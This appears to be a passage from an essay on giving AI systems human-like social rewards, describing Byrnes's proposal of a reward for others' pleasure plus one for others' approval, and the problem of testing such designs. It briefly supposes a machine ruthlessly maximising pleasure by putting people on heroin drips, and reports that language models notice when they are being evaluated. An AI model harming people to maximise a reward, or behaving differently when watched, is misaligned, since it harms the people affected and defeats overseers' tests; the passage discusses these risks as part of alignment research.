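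In his own research, Byrnes proposes giving a machine a reward for other people's pleasure, but he thinks a machine with sympathy alone could still be ruthless. It might strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip, because that would maximise pleasure. It might also extend its sympathy to the wrong things, such as teddy bears, and give them resources that should go to people. He therefore wants to add a second reward, based on the approval of others. In humans, this reward grows into pride in being honest and helpful. His proposal is the most developed of those discussed here, though he says it needs much more scrutiny.

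Any of these designs would need a test, and the tests used on humans don't transfer well to machines. The dot experiment depends on reaction times, which probably mean something different in a machine. Invented scenarios work only if the machine believes they are real, and Byrnes has heard that language models already notice when someone is evaluating them.
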